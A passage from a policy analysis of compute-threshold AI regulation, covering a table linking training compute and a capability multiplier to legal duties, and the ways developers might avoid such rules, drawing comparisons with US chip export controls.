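| Training compute of at least (FLOP) | Duties apply if M is at least |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1 |
| 3.2 × 10^24 | 5.2 |
| 10^24 | 27 |
| 3.2 × 10^23 | 139 |
| 10^23 | 720 |

With a table, a developer would only have to find its model's row, and the law wouldn't contain an exponent. The table would be somewhat less accurate than the formula. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and an M of 5 would not be covered, although the formula would count it as 3.1 × 10^25. Smaller steps would reduce such errors but make the table longer.

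Part of Ord's objection still holds. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but it can't be certain which row of this table applies until it has tested the model. Complex rules are also harder to follow. When the US introduced its first AI chip rules in 2022, one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could fully understand them, and that other companies would either break the rules unknowingly or give up legitimate trade to be safe. The bureau disagreed, but it simplified the calculations. An AI law with several areas of risk, each with its own tests and table, could easily draw the same complaint.

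### Avoidance

Companies design products around whatever a rule measures. The 2022 chip rules limited how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia designed chips for China around that limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The bureau dropped the limit in 2023 and added the one on performance density. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) quotes the bureau as wanting to stop buyers from getting the same power by combining a larger number of smaller chips. For example, four chips with a TPP of 2,000 each have a combined TPP of 8,000, though each is well under the limit of 4,800. If each chip has an area of 300 square millimetres, its performance density is 6.7, so the newer rule covers it.

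The equivalent for inference is splitting a task into short calls or among several companies. Under the illustrative clause, splitting wouldn't change whether a model is over the threshold, because M comes from a test that counts every call and discarded attempt. But it could matter for a law that used actual customer records, and for the duty on companies that supply systems. Paragraph 7 therefore lets the agency treat the parts as one when they work toward the same result.

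The details of such a rule can matter more than the exchange rate. Under Adjusted Peak Performance, exporters don't add up the servers in a cluster if ordinary networking equipment such as Ethernet connects them. In the bureau's guide, a four-processor server has a rating of 0.00624, and so does a cluster of any number of these servers. A cluster of 1,024 of them, with 4,096 processors in total, is therefore far below the control level of 0.75. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 equally fast processors has a rating of 6.39, more than eight times the control level, because a specially designed network connects them. The rule treated ordinary clusters more leniently because they were already widely available abroad and less suited to the most sensitive work. An AI law that added up only the calls made through a single account would create a similar gap without such a good reason.

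The same problem arises when one firm trains a model and leaves the heavy inference to a subsidiary or contractor. If regulators look at the result, they don't have to decide which firm is the "real" developer, but the law still has to specify who files the reports. The simplest rule is that the developer reports the model and whoever sells the finished system reports the system, even if they belong to the same group.

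A developer can also hide a large model instead of a large inference budget. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that the developer never releases and uses only to train a smaller one below it. They suggest regulating the smaller model whenever its teacher is over the threshold. Paragraph 2 of the illustrative clause counts the inference that produced the training data, including data the developer has published, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A law would also need to adopt their suggestion to close this gap completely.

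Deliberately weak testing is the hardest kind of avoidance to prove. A developer that wants a low M could choose poor prompts or leave out a useful tool, but an honest, careless tester could get the same result. Paragraph 4 requires the best method in the Annex, and the agency or an outside laboratory could repeat the test on a sample of models. Erben and colleagues suggest an easy way to check training reports, which is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would also help detect weak tests. Better training methods can also explain a high score, so the agency should question the developer about an unusual result before imposing a penalty.

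Many laws include a general rule against arrangements made mainly to avoid the law. Such a rule would cover tricks nobody has thought of yet, but the agency would have to prove a motive, and companies have many ordinary reasons to use small models, short calls and outside contractors. Under paragraph 7, the agency would only have to show that the parts work toward the same result, which is easier to establish and doesn't accuse anybody of cheating. If a general rule is also added, it would be best to use it only for penalties, where motive ought to matter.
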